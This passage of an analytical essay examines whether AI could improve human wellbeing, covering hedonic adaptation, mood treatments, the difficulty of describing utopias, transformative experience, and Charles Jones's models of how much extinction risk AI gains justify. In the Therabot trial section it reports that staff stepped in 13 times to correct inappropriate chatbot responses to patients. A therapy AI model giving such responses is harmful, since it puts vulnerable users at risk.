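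AI used this way does much more to improve results than to improve lives. The woman in Bostrom's story enjoys her new art because her own mind can grasp it. If someone asks a machine to compose music she can't follow, she gets the music, but her experience of it is as limited as before.

### Whether people get used to everything

Moods may be harder to improve than memory, because people adapt to gains as well as losses. The strongest version of this idea is that each person has a set point, a level of happiness they return to whatever happens to them.

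The study that popularised the idea that people adapt to good and bad fortune is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same area and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, present happiness averaged 4.0 among the winners, 3.8 among their neighbours and 3.0 among the paralysed group. The winners were only slightly happier than their neighbours, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than both. Brickman's team interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't track whether anyone adapted.

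Panel studies can show whether changes in life satisfaction last, because they question the same people year after year. Richard Lucas and colleagues used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984, to show that people who marry are on average a little more satisfied around the wedding but return to their earlier level within a few years. People who lose their jobs recover only partly, even after finding new ones, and people who become severely disabled remain much less satisfied for years. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener used 17 years of the panel's data to compare people's average satisfaction in the first five years with that in the last five. About a quarter had changed significantly, and 9% had moved by three points or more on a ten-point scale.

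So set points can move, but the clearest lasting changes are declines. The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from Sweden, where winners of large lottery prizes were still slightly more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

Life events such as weddings and redundancies change people's circumstances but leave the brain's way of responding to them the same. A treatment that altered that response might avoid adaptation, or it might produce tolerance, as heroin and cocaine do, with the same dose giving less and less pleasure. Which happens will depend on the treatment, and surveys about life events can't tell us in advance.

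### What heritability does and doesn't limit

In twin studies, genetic differences account for roughly 40% of the variation in people's wellbeing. In 1996 the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen put the figure for the stable part of happiness at about 80%, and concluded that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, a claim Lykken later took back.

Height shows why heritability sets no ceiling on a trait. Height is about 80% heritable, yet South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in one population, under their current conditions, is due to genes. When food and medicine improve for nearly everyone, the whole population can grow taller while genes still explain the same share of the differences.

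Even under present conditions, a heritability of 40% leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the other 60% came entirely from things people could change, a person with average genes who moved from average conditions to the best 2% would rise by about 1.5 standard deviations, to around the 94th percentile. This estimate is too high, because part of the 60% is luck and survey error. But twin studies don't cover the effects of new drugs or implants, so they set no limit on what those could do.

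### Treating depression

Most experiments on mood involve people who are ill. One example is the trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver talking therapy. It was the first clinical trial of its kind, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

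Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three groups. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, users with depression improved by 6.1 points after four weeks and 7.9 after eight, compared with 2.6 and 4.2 for those on the waiting list. News reports said depression fell by 51%. Roughly half of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to join trials when they feel worst.

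The remaining difference is still large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations, and users said they trusted Therabot about as much as they would a therapist. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which makes any treatment look better by comparison. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from the chatbot. We would learn more about what happens when millions of people use such a system from a trial that compared it with human therapists, without staff watching.

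Psilocybin, the active chemical in magic mushrooms, acts faster. In a 2022 trial of 233 people whose depression had not responded to other drugs, those who took one full dose improved by 12 points on a 60-point scale within three weeks, compared with 5.4 for those who took a tiny dose. In a later and larger trial, reported in 2025, the advantage over placebo was 3.6 points after six weeks. Nearly everyone can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to improve.

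Deep brain stimulation shows how misleading early results can be. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electric current to the brain. In 2005, four of the first six patients with severe depression improved greatly. Researchers then implanted electrodes in 90 patients and switched them on in only some. After six months, 20% of those receiving current had improved substantially, and so had 17% of those receiving none. About half of all the patients were much better after two years with the current on, but by then there was no group without current for comparison.

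These three very different treatments each seem to help some patients, which supports Amodei's view that depression is a solvable problem, though none comes close to curing most people who try it.

### Raising the moods of people who are well

An average person's happiness would have to rise by about two standard deviations to reach the level of the happiest 2% of the population. No treatment has produced a lasting change of that size in healthy people, and hardly anyone has tried to produce one.

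The most suggestive experiment is a small one from 2006, in which Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin to 36 healthy volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. On another day, the volunteers took methylphenidate as a comparison. Fourteen months later, 58% ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and 64% said it had increased their wellbeing or life satisfaction at least moderately. About a third had felt strong fear during the session. Most of the volunteers were religious or spiritual, and they had signed up for such an experience, so other people might gain less.

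This shows that a chemical can reliably produce the kind of moments the peak-experience argument relies on, but not that people could have them every day or that the hundredth would mean as much as the first.

Amodei also suggests a gentler method, an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps her do it better. Therabot is the closest thing researchers have tested, but its users were unwell when they started. A person who is already content has fewer bad habits of thought for a coach to correct, just as a good student gains less from modafinil.

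### Happier than anyone has been

Surveys could not detect a mood above the human range even if someone had one. A person who already rates her life at 10 out of 10 cannot give a higher answer. Depression questionnaires are worse for this purpose, because a cheerful person and an ecstatic one both score zero.

Matthis Synofzik and colleagues reported in 2012 that a 33-year-old German man with deep brain stimulation for anxiety and compulsions had felt almost overwhelmingly happy when his doctors tried a higher setting. He later asked them to turn up the current a little so that he would be somewhat happier than his treatment required, but they refused. His case suggests that people may be able to feel happier than ordinary contentment, but also that the upper end of that range is uncomfortable, because he was afraid of losing control at the highest setting.

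A better human example for Pearce's proposal is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery in her sixties. She has felt little pain all her life, and sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it. She scored zero for both anxiety and depression. In 2019 geneticists found that she lacks part of a stretch of DNA they named FAAH-OUT. This DNA normally helps maintain production of an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical resembling the active ingredient in cannabis. Her blood contains unusually large amounts of anandamide.

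Cameron worked as a teacher, raised children and lived normally, so a person can evidently manage with very little fear or pain. She is also forgetful, which may be another effect of the mutation. Her case shows that a person can be spared most suffering, but it provides no evidence that her joys are greater than other people's.

Drug companies had already tried to copy part of Cameron's condition with pills that block the same enzyme. One from Pfizer raised anandamide as intended but did not relieve arthritis pain. Another killed a healthy volunteer in France in 2016 and put five more in hospital, probably because it also blocked other enzymes. Cameron has had her mutation since before birth, and it changes the activity of many other genes, so raising one chemical in an adult may never reproduce its effects. A treatment that copied her condition more closely would have to switch off FAAH-OUT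 itself, and the first people to try it would almost certainly be patients in severe pain.

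## What our failure to describe a good future shows

Jo Cameron can tell people what it is like to live with almost no pain or fear, but nobody has lived the lives that Bostrom and Pearce hope for. People have to judge those lives from descriptions, and descriptions of very good worlds usually put readers off. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943) in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, called favourable utopias "invariably unappetising". He noted that preachers could terrify a congregation with the details of hell but fell back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss" to describe heaven.

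Orwell thought that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. Such a man will be delighted when the pain stops, but its absence won't keep him happy for the rest of his life.

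People's failure to describe a good future doesn't show that they couldn't live well in one. A contented retired couple might not want to change anything about an ordinary Tuesday, even if few people who read a full account of it would envy them.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains the problem in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) by saying that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He thinks they sound dull because they leave out conflict, which people need for humour, friendship and the satisfaction of getting through something hard. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and any one of them appeals to few people. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, so any invented world seems to lack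 something.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, choose their jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and someone playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. Other details make the picture worse, since the community also raises children together, forbids people to thank one another, and employs counsellors to help members follow its code of self-control.

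By then it sounds to him almost like *Brave New World*, the famous 1932 dystopian novel by Aldous Huxley, Julian Huxley's brother. In the book, the state breeds and raises all children, and a student recalls how horrible it was to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. A character called the Savage demands God, poetry and danger instead of comfort. When a ruler replies that this means claiming the right to grow old and to catch syphilis and typhoid, the Savage claims those rights too. Readers often admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a nightmare, but Karnofsky suspects this is easy, since almost any future would sound dull, homogeneous and alien if described in enough detail.

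Karnofsky is probably right about *Walden Two*, but *Brave New World* is a poor example. Huxley's rulers stunt embryos to produce a class of menial workers and condition children to accept their place, so a reader who is horrified has understood the book. Karnofsky also identified his three causes mainly by examining his own reactions. To test them, someone would have to write versions of one utopia that differed only in, say, how much conflict they contained, and see which version people liked best.

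### What Karnofsky's survey found

Karnofsky tested which utopias people like. He took the most appealing descriptions he could find, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people, recruited online, to rate them on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4. In the highest-rated one, everyone was rich, fulfilled and surrounded by friends, and could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else's life. This result surprised him because the sample leaned heavily to the political left. A utopia he wrote around government scored very badly.

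Single features did much better. In his sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. All three describe the absence of something bad, like the absence of a toothache, so they belong with the first of the two hopes for advanced AI, the removal of misery.

The gap between how people rate features and how they rate whole worlds may be very weak evidence about the worlds themselves. Suppose a description has ten features, and each reader has an independent 10% chance of disliking each one. Every feature is then popular, but only about 35% of readers (0.9¹⁰) will like all ten. If disliking one feature is enough to spoil a world for a reader, the other 65% will dislike a world made up entirely of popular features.

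Disagreement between readers could also produce low averages. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) studied the ideal societies of ordinary people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States. Most people's visions fell into four types: Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. If a country were divided equally among the four, and everyone gave their own vision 5 and the others 3, each vision would average 3.5. None would reach 4, even though everyone considered one of them perfect.

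The wording of such questions also affects the answers. A commenter on *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that more people accepted a hypothetical treatment to halt ageing when the question guaranteed them good health. Karnofsky's survey is good evidence that no single description pleases nearly everyone, but it doesn't measure how much people would enjoy living in any of these worlds, because none of the raters had lived in one.

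### From a world without cancer to constant pleasure

Karnofsky offers a range of utopias and lets readers find the point that suits them. The most conservative is today's world, except that nobody gets cancer. That is hard to object to but not very inspiring. Readers can improve on it by removing other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger. In the most radical, which many people regard as a dystopia, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, and nothing else about present life needs to survive.

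One of the worlds in between keeps careers, competition, jealousy and failed ambitions, but nobody needs to work for food or medicine, and violence does no lasting damage. People make far more ambitious art. One work puts the listener through about fifty years of an invented woman's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart. After the divorce she walks into a bar and hears a band play a song that perfectly fits the moment. Critics review the whole work as a song. In a more radical version of this world, nearly everyone suffers much less from failure and envy, thanks to meditation and similar practices. Karnofsky admits that this version already feels a little duller and stranger.

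The medical part of Amodei's forecast is near the conservative end of this range, since it mostly lists diseases that people would no longer have. Pearce's gradients of bliss are near the other end, although he would keep the ups and downs that constant maximum pleasure would remove.

Karnofsky then combines the worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the conservative world, the radical world and the two in between. Before going through a door, each person decides how she will be able to change her mind. She might remember throughout that she can leave by silently reciting a code, or she might forget the waiting room exists, find herself back there after ten years and choose again. People live long enough for two tries of 60 to 70 years behind every door, or roughly 500 years in all, and anyone may design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this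 arrangement somewhat satisfying, which he would not say of any of the four worlds alone.

The doors deal well with homogeneity, but they separate people who want different things. If a woman prefers the calmer world and her husband does not, one of them must give in or they must part. Their young children would have to live behind a door someone else chose. The doors also cannot satisfy people whose ideal concerns everyone, such as a believer who wants all of humanity to worship together, or an egalitarian who objects to great inequality even behind a door she will never open.

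### Concrete and sublime descriptions

Carlsmith divides descriptions of utopia into concrete ones, which picture a particular life on a human scale, and sublime ones, which stress how far the best future lies beyond present understanding. His friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day is a concrete utopia. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is the best sublime one that Carlsmith knows.

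Unlike Orwell, Carlsmith worries less that concrete utopias sound unappealing than that they are too small. He quotes Bostrom, who in 2015 imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and giving, as one reason to do it, that they could have a lot of bananas. Humans can have all the bananas they want, but someone who knew only that would know almost nothing about human life. Carlsmith thinks most concrete utopias have the same flaw, because they give people with present-day minds better houses, better politics and more leisure.

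Sublime descriptions of heaven avoid concrete details such as bananas, but they say little about what it would be like. Believers can look forward to a heaven where they will see their families again. "Eternal union with God" may be a truer description, but it gives them much less to look forward to. Similarly, few people fear "separation from God" as much as they fear fire. Karnofsky found a similar dilemma in describing utopias. A utopia of free choice offends few people, but most find it hard to picture and so are not much moved by it.

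Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find a way between the two in Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. He asked what would keep life worth living once technology had removed its familiar hardships. One of his rules is to judge a utopia by a typical day for someone who has long been used to it, and to ignore how she felt when she first heard about it. A heaven with no work sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but two months later he may be bored. Yudkowsky also argued that challenges should become more interesting instead of disappearing, since making a game effortless does not improve it. He thought people should achieve things by their own strength, keep finding things that are really new to them, and have reason to expect pleasant surprises that nobody has described to them in advance.

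These rules are a good remedy for dullness. They also explain why a complete description of a good future would spoil part of it, since people aren't surprised by what they have already read about. But Yudkowsky drew the rules from what people enjoy now, so they may only reflect our present tastes. A mind unlike ours might be happy without challenges, just as people are happy without being able to navigate by magnetism.

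The "common-sense utopia" that MacAskill and Moorhouse published in 2025 avoids these problems by mostly listing what people are free to do and what is absent, much like the description that did best in Karnofsky's survey. It leaves out what anybody does on a typical day, which is probably why it is hard to dislike but also hard to long for. That was enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who needed only a world that most readers would accept as good.

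### Choosing an experience that would change the chooser

Better writing would not solve the problem if some experiences can't be conveyed in words. The American philosopher L. A. Paul developed this idea in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In her terms, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, as seeing colour for the first time does. It is personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. Some experiences do both, and Paul's best-known example is having a first child.

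When people choose between, say, a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, they imagine how good each would be for them and weigh this against how likely things are to go well. Paul argues that nobody can choose a transformative experience in this way. A woman who has never had a child cannot learn by imagination what it would be like to be the mother of her own child. And if motherhood will change what she wants, she could judge the choice by her present desires or by the ones she would acquire, and these may conflict.

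Paul also imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that life as a vampire is marvellous and that you can't understand it while you are human. But becoming vampires also gave them the desires by which they judge that life, so their enthusiasm does not settle whether you should join them.

The problem affects some hopes for AI much more than others. Another ten healthy years would resemble the years a person has already had, so she can assess them in the ordinary way. Most cures can be assessed the same way, because patients usually remember being well. One exception, which Paul discusses, is cochlear implants for people deaf from birth. A memory several times better than any human's would probably be epistemically transformative. Raising a person's moods far above the present range might be transformative in both ways, since it would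 change how things feel to her and what she wants.

Some philosophers reply that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Elizabeth Harman points out that a woman deciding whether to have a child can observe parents and ask them. This is a good answer for parenthood, because billions of people have had children, including many who resemble her. It helps less with enhancement beyond the human range, which nobody has tried. It would help later volunteers more than the first ones, as long as the early volunteers were not like the vampires.

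Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, treats the unknown value as another uncertainty. If a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that an enhancement would make her life 20 units better and a 40% chance that it would make it 10 units worse, its expected value is 8 units, and she can decide without imagining the enhanced life. Paul objects that a person who chooses her own future this way treats herself as a statistic. A more practical difficulty is that she has little basis for the 60% when nobody has had the enhancement.

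Pettigrew handles changing desires by giving weight to both the present and the future self. Suppose that the woman now rates an ordinary life at 6 and an enhanced life at 2, but that after the change she would rate the ordinary life at 3 and the enhanced one at 9. If *w* is the weight she gives to her future self, the enhanced life is better when

2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* > 6(1 − *w*) + 3*w*,

which means that *w* is more than 0.4. The sum assumes that both selves use the same scale, which is hard to establish. But it does identify what Agar and Bostrom disagree about. Agar would set *w* close to zero, and Bostrom would set it considerably higher.

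Paul suggests that people may choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That could be a good reason for a curious person to try an enhancement, but someone without that curiosity is not making a mistake by declining. Curiosity also does not distinguish good experiences from bad ones, since a person would discover something by going blind too.

### Whether an unimaginable future would be bad

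Even if every description of a much better world repels people, they cannot conclude that such a world would be bad unless good futures are much easier to describe attractively than bad ones. Suppose someone thinks a certain future is as likely to be good as bad, and expects its description to put people off 95% of the time if it is good and 99% if it is bad. When the description does put people off, her probability that the future is good falls only from 50% to 49%.

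The 95% is more plausible given that people in the past would have had similar trouble with the present. A commenter on *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines explaining modern society to an educated European from a thousand years ago. The European would want to know how a country kept order when God had not chosen its ruler, and why God had not punished so much moneylending with floods and plagues. Yudkowsky likewise thought that a visitor from the past would be horrified by some of the things that had gone right, and that a realistic good future should therefore shock us in some way.

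These examples are weaker than they seem, because people today are judging a dispute between the past and themselves. The medieval visitor might be wrong about moneylending but right that we have lost something valuable, such as a shared faith. Still, the examples show that shock is a poor test of whether a society is good. When people can give a reason for their dislike, the reason deserves an answer. Someone who rejects *Walden Two* because she wants to raise her own children has pictured the place quite clearly and found a real fault in it, at least for her, which tells us much more than if she had said only that it gives her the creeps.

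### Whether it would be better than we think

Carlsmith's use of the bananas suggests the opposite conclusion, that the best future would be far better than anything people can picture. That may be true, since the best of a huge range of possibilities is likely to include things nobody has thought of. But it is not evidence about which future we will actually get. Apes could not have imagined symphonies or trench warfare. To predict what the arrival of humans would mean for those who stayed apes, they would have needed to imagine chainsaws clearing the forests they lived in.

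People who cannot picture the future should be less certain about how good or bad it would be. Suppose a woman's best guess is that enhanced life would be about as good as her present one. Learning that she cannot imagine enhanced life should make her accept that her guess may be far off, but it gives her no reason to raise or lower it. Bostrom and Carlsmith have other arguments for optimism, based on the best moments of human lives and the physical limits of brains. The difficulty of imagining posthuman life does not make those arguments any stronger.

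### Small, reversible steps

Great uncertainty does make the ability to change one's mind more valuable. Suppose that an enhancement is equally likely to make a person's life 10 units better or 10 units worse. If it is permanent, its expected value is zero. If she can try it first and give it up when it goes badly, losing only 1 unit, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or 4.5 units. If the uncertainty were greater, with a possible gain or loss of 100 units, the same trial would be worth 49.5.

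This supports Karnofsky, who thinks people will improve the world gradually through many separate decisions, rather than by designing a utopia and then building it. He thinks much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but might seem fine to someone who had lived through all the changes one at a time. He points out that casual sex has become much more common since *Brave New World* appeared, as Huxley feared, but people who want to be monogamous still can be. A change that sounds dreadful when everyone has to adopt it may be welcome when only some people do. MacAskill's viatopia is based on the same preference for keeping options open.

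Paul's vampires show how a trial can fail. If an enhancement makes people approve of it, they will not give it up even when it has made their lives worse. In the example of 10 units, if nine out of ten people whom the enhancement makes worse off come to like it anyway and keep it, the value of the trial falls from 4.5 units to 0.45. A good trial would therefore have to return people to their old selves for a while, with their memories of the enhancement intact, and let them decide then. Karnofsky's waiting room does something like this by bringing people back after ten years, provided they return with the desires they had when they left. Patients who have tried a higher setting on a brain implant can already go back to the old one and compare, but gene therapy does not yet allow this.

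Small steps can also lead somewhere that nobody would have chosen. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "drifting" to describe how people sometimes change their whole lives through a series of minor decisions, none of which they recognise as important. If each step in enhancement is acceptable to people who have taken the previous one, they may never ask whether they would have accepted the total change at the beginning. Occasional comparisons with people who declined would help, if enough people decline. But a step that is reversible for one person may not be reversible for a society. Once most lawyers take a drug that lets them work without sleep, a lawyer who stops taking it may lose her job.

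So there are good reasons to take small, reversible steps, but our inability to imagine a good future provides only some of them. It explains why trying things is more useful than arguing about descriptions. We still have to show, separately for each technology, that a trial will be conducted honestly and that mistakes can be reversed, and some choices can't be tried on a small scale.

### Violence in utopian causes

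Many people distrust utopias because of what others have done to bring them about. Open Utopia's *Introduction* lists Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Maoist China as places where bold attempts to create an imagined future ended in disaster. It still argues that people need utopia more than ever, because they have stopped believing in alternatives to the present.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a 1947 lecture that trying to build an ideal society itself leads to violence. No experiment can show which society is ideal, so people who insist on building different ones cannot settle their dispute by reasoning and will end up using force. Building one takes decades, so they must also silence anyone who changes their mind along the way. Popper advised reformers to fight definite evils such as hunger and disease, because people can agree about those. Respondents to Karnofsky's survey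 agreed about hunger and violence but disagreed about every complete utopia, which fits Popper's advice.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, warned that if people believe a perfect and permanent society is within reach, hardly any sacrifice will seem too great. The huge numbers in "Astronomical Waste" could be misused to excuse almost any crime. Bostrom drew a cautious conclusion from them, but anyone who accepts them without moral limits on their actions has the belief Berlin feared, whether they want to hurry AI or stop it.

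The history does not show that imagining a better world makes people violent. A list of utopian disasters leaves out the utopians who hurt nobody. In 1967 admirers of *Walden Two* founded Twin Oaks, a community in Virginia. It dropped much of Skinner's scheme and still has about a hundred members, who may leave when they like. The list also leaves out atrocities that had no utopian purpose. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo for profit, and millions died. Orwell thought fascism came partly from a wish to avoid a world that was too rational and too comfortable.

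Utopian thinking seems to stir people to act. In *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018), people prompted to think about an ideal society were more willing to criticise and change their own. The study measured intentions, not later behaviour, and a willingness to change society could serve good or terrible causes.

*What if AI development goes well* defends planning for a good future by arguing that a plan can leave people free to live differently, and that planners can revise it when they think of something better. Both points are correct, but whether either happens depends on who has power over whom. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao in a private letter that the Great Leap Forward, Mao's plan to modernise the country within a few years, was going badly wrong. Mao could have revised the plan, but he removed Peng from office and pressed on, and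 the famine it caused killed tens of millions of people.

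## How much risk the gains would justify, and who should decide

If a mistake in building superintelligence would kill everyone, its builders can't try it on a small scale, so they have to judge beforehand how large a risk the gains are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used standard economic models to find out what that judgment depends on.

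### How fast extra income loses value

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. People choose how many years to use AI, then keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones says he made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

American safety regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. They gain 10% from using advanced AI, so they should start. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12%, and they should never start.

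As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying, and an extra dollar is worth less to them. In the model, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

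If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years.

The value of γ matters so much because it determines how much welfare greater consumption can add. If a year of average American life today counts as 6 units of welfare, and *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average, then a year is worth 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1 and 7 − 1/*c* when γ is 2. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 units, without limit. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and even infinite wealth brings the total only to 7, so it makes little sense to take a large risk of losing 6 units to gain at most one.

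Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because lower values imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. But the ceiling of 7 units limits only what money can do for people as they are now. If enhancement made each year of life twice as good, a year would be worth 12 units instead of 6, a far larger gain than income could bring. Jones's models don't include that possibility, so they can't show how much risk Bostrom's posthuman lives would justify.

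Poorer people should also accept more risk than richer people, but only if the growth reaches them. With γ at 2, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. By this reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, because they are very rich.

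### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth does

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, when people first adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles the average life to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

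| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%. Infinite consumption would raise the value of a year from 6 units to 7, which alone would justify a risk of about 14%, but ordinary growth would have brought people about half of that gain anyway.

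The value of extra years isn't limited in the same way, because each one adds another 6 or 7 units. Jones in effect discounts future welfare by 1% a year, which makes a life expectancy of 100 years worth 50 present years and one of 200 years worth about 67. Longer life alone therefore justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. Jones says that deaths from ageing and deaths from a catastrophe are "in the same units", since people lose years of life in both cases. His figures are much lower than the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model, mainly because he assumes that life expectancy doubles, while Bostrom multiplies it by 35.

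In this model, caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, and γ is 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also doubles the lifespan, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In "Astronomical Waste", by contrast, concern for the future favours patience. The results differ because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so people who decline lose the longer lives for ever. If they could have the same benefits later and more safely, most of the case for accepting 91% would disappear. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

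Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple one, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Diminishing returns to years of life

Bostrom also assumes diminishing returns, but his γ is only 0.26, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.35. His value and Jones's can both be right, because Jones's γ describes how quickly extra spending loses value within a year, while Bostrom's describes how quickly extra good years lose value within a life.

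Extra years of life need not lose value at the same rate as extra consumption. A second car adds little because its owner can drive only one at a time and has no more hours in which to enjoy it, whereas another decade of life gives her more time to enjoy the first car. On Jones's figures with γ at 2, doubling a person's consumption makes each year about 8% better, while on Bostrom's, doubling the length of her life makes the whole life 67% better.

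Bostrom's formula would also give absurd results with Jones's numbers. If γ were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even the slightest chance of it, including the risk of crossing a road. Jones avoids this problem by giving death a value of zero and adding a constant to the value of being alive.

His result depends on counting extra years at nearly full value. Applying Bostrom's curve to Jones's discounted years lowers the risk justified by a doubled lifespan from 25% to about 19%. On the "full cup" view that years after seventy add almost nothing, the justified risk would fall close to zero.

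### How much to spend on reducing the risk

An acceptable risk may still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

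His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people now alive. Also counting one future generation of the same size would raise the figure to 29.5% of GDP a year.

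Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Gilson reports that Jones thinks the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

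The weakest part of the calculation is how much spending would reduce the risk, which Jones also assumes. Few researchers know how to do the work, and they could not use hundreds of billions of dollars well next year. But the comparison with COVID-19 counts lost economic activity as spending, so the economic losses from slowing down AI would count too. The paper therefore gives stronger support for doing much more to reduce the risk than for any particular budget.

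Companies have little reason to do this alone. Jones told Gilson that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks its rivals will race whatever it does and thinks it may be safer than they are. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

### What people say about living longer

Jones's models assign a value to extra years of life, but researchers can also ask people directly whether they want them. In 2013, according to Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, most Americans said they would not want treatments that let people live decades longer, though about two-thirds expected most others to want them. Neergaard (2013) reported for the Associated Press that 56% of those surveyed turned down a life of 120 years.

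Twelve years later, people still named ages not far above today's life expectancy. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), 29% of 8,750 adults wanted to reach 100. Only 7% named 120 or more, according to Pew's detailed results. Pew asked until what age they would want to live "if you had a choice", and did not mention health.

Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that promising good health greatly increased the appeal of longer lives. According to the review *Bridging expectations and science*, when physical and mental health were guaranteed, 79.7% wanted to live beyond 120 and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely. Without that guarantee, 65.3% preferred to live only to 85.

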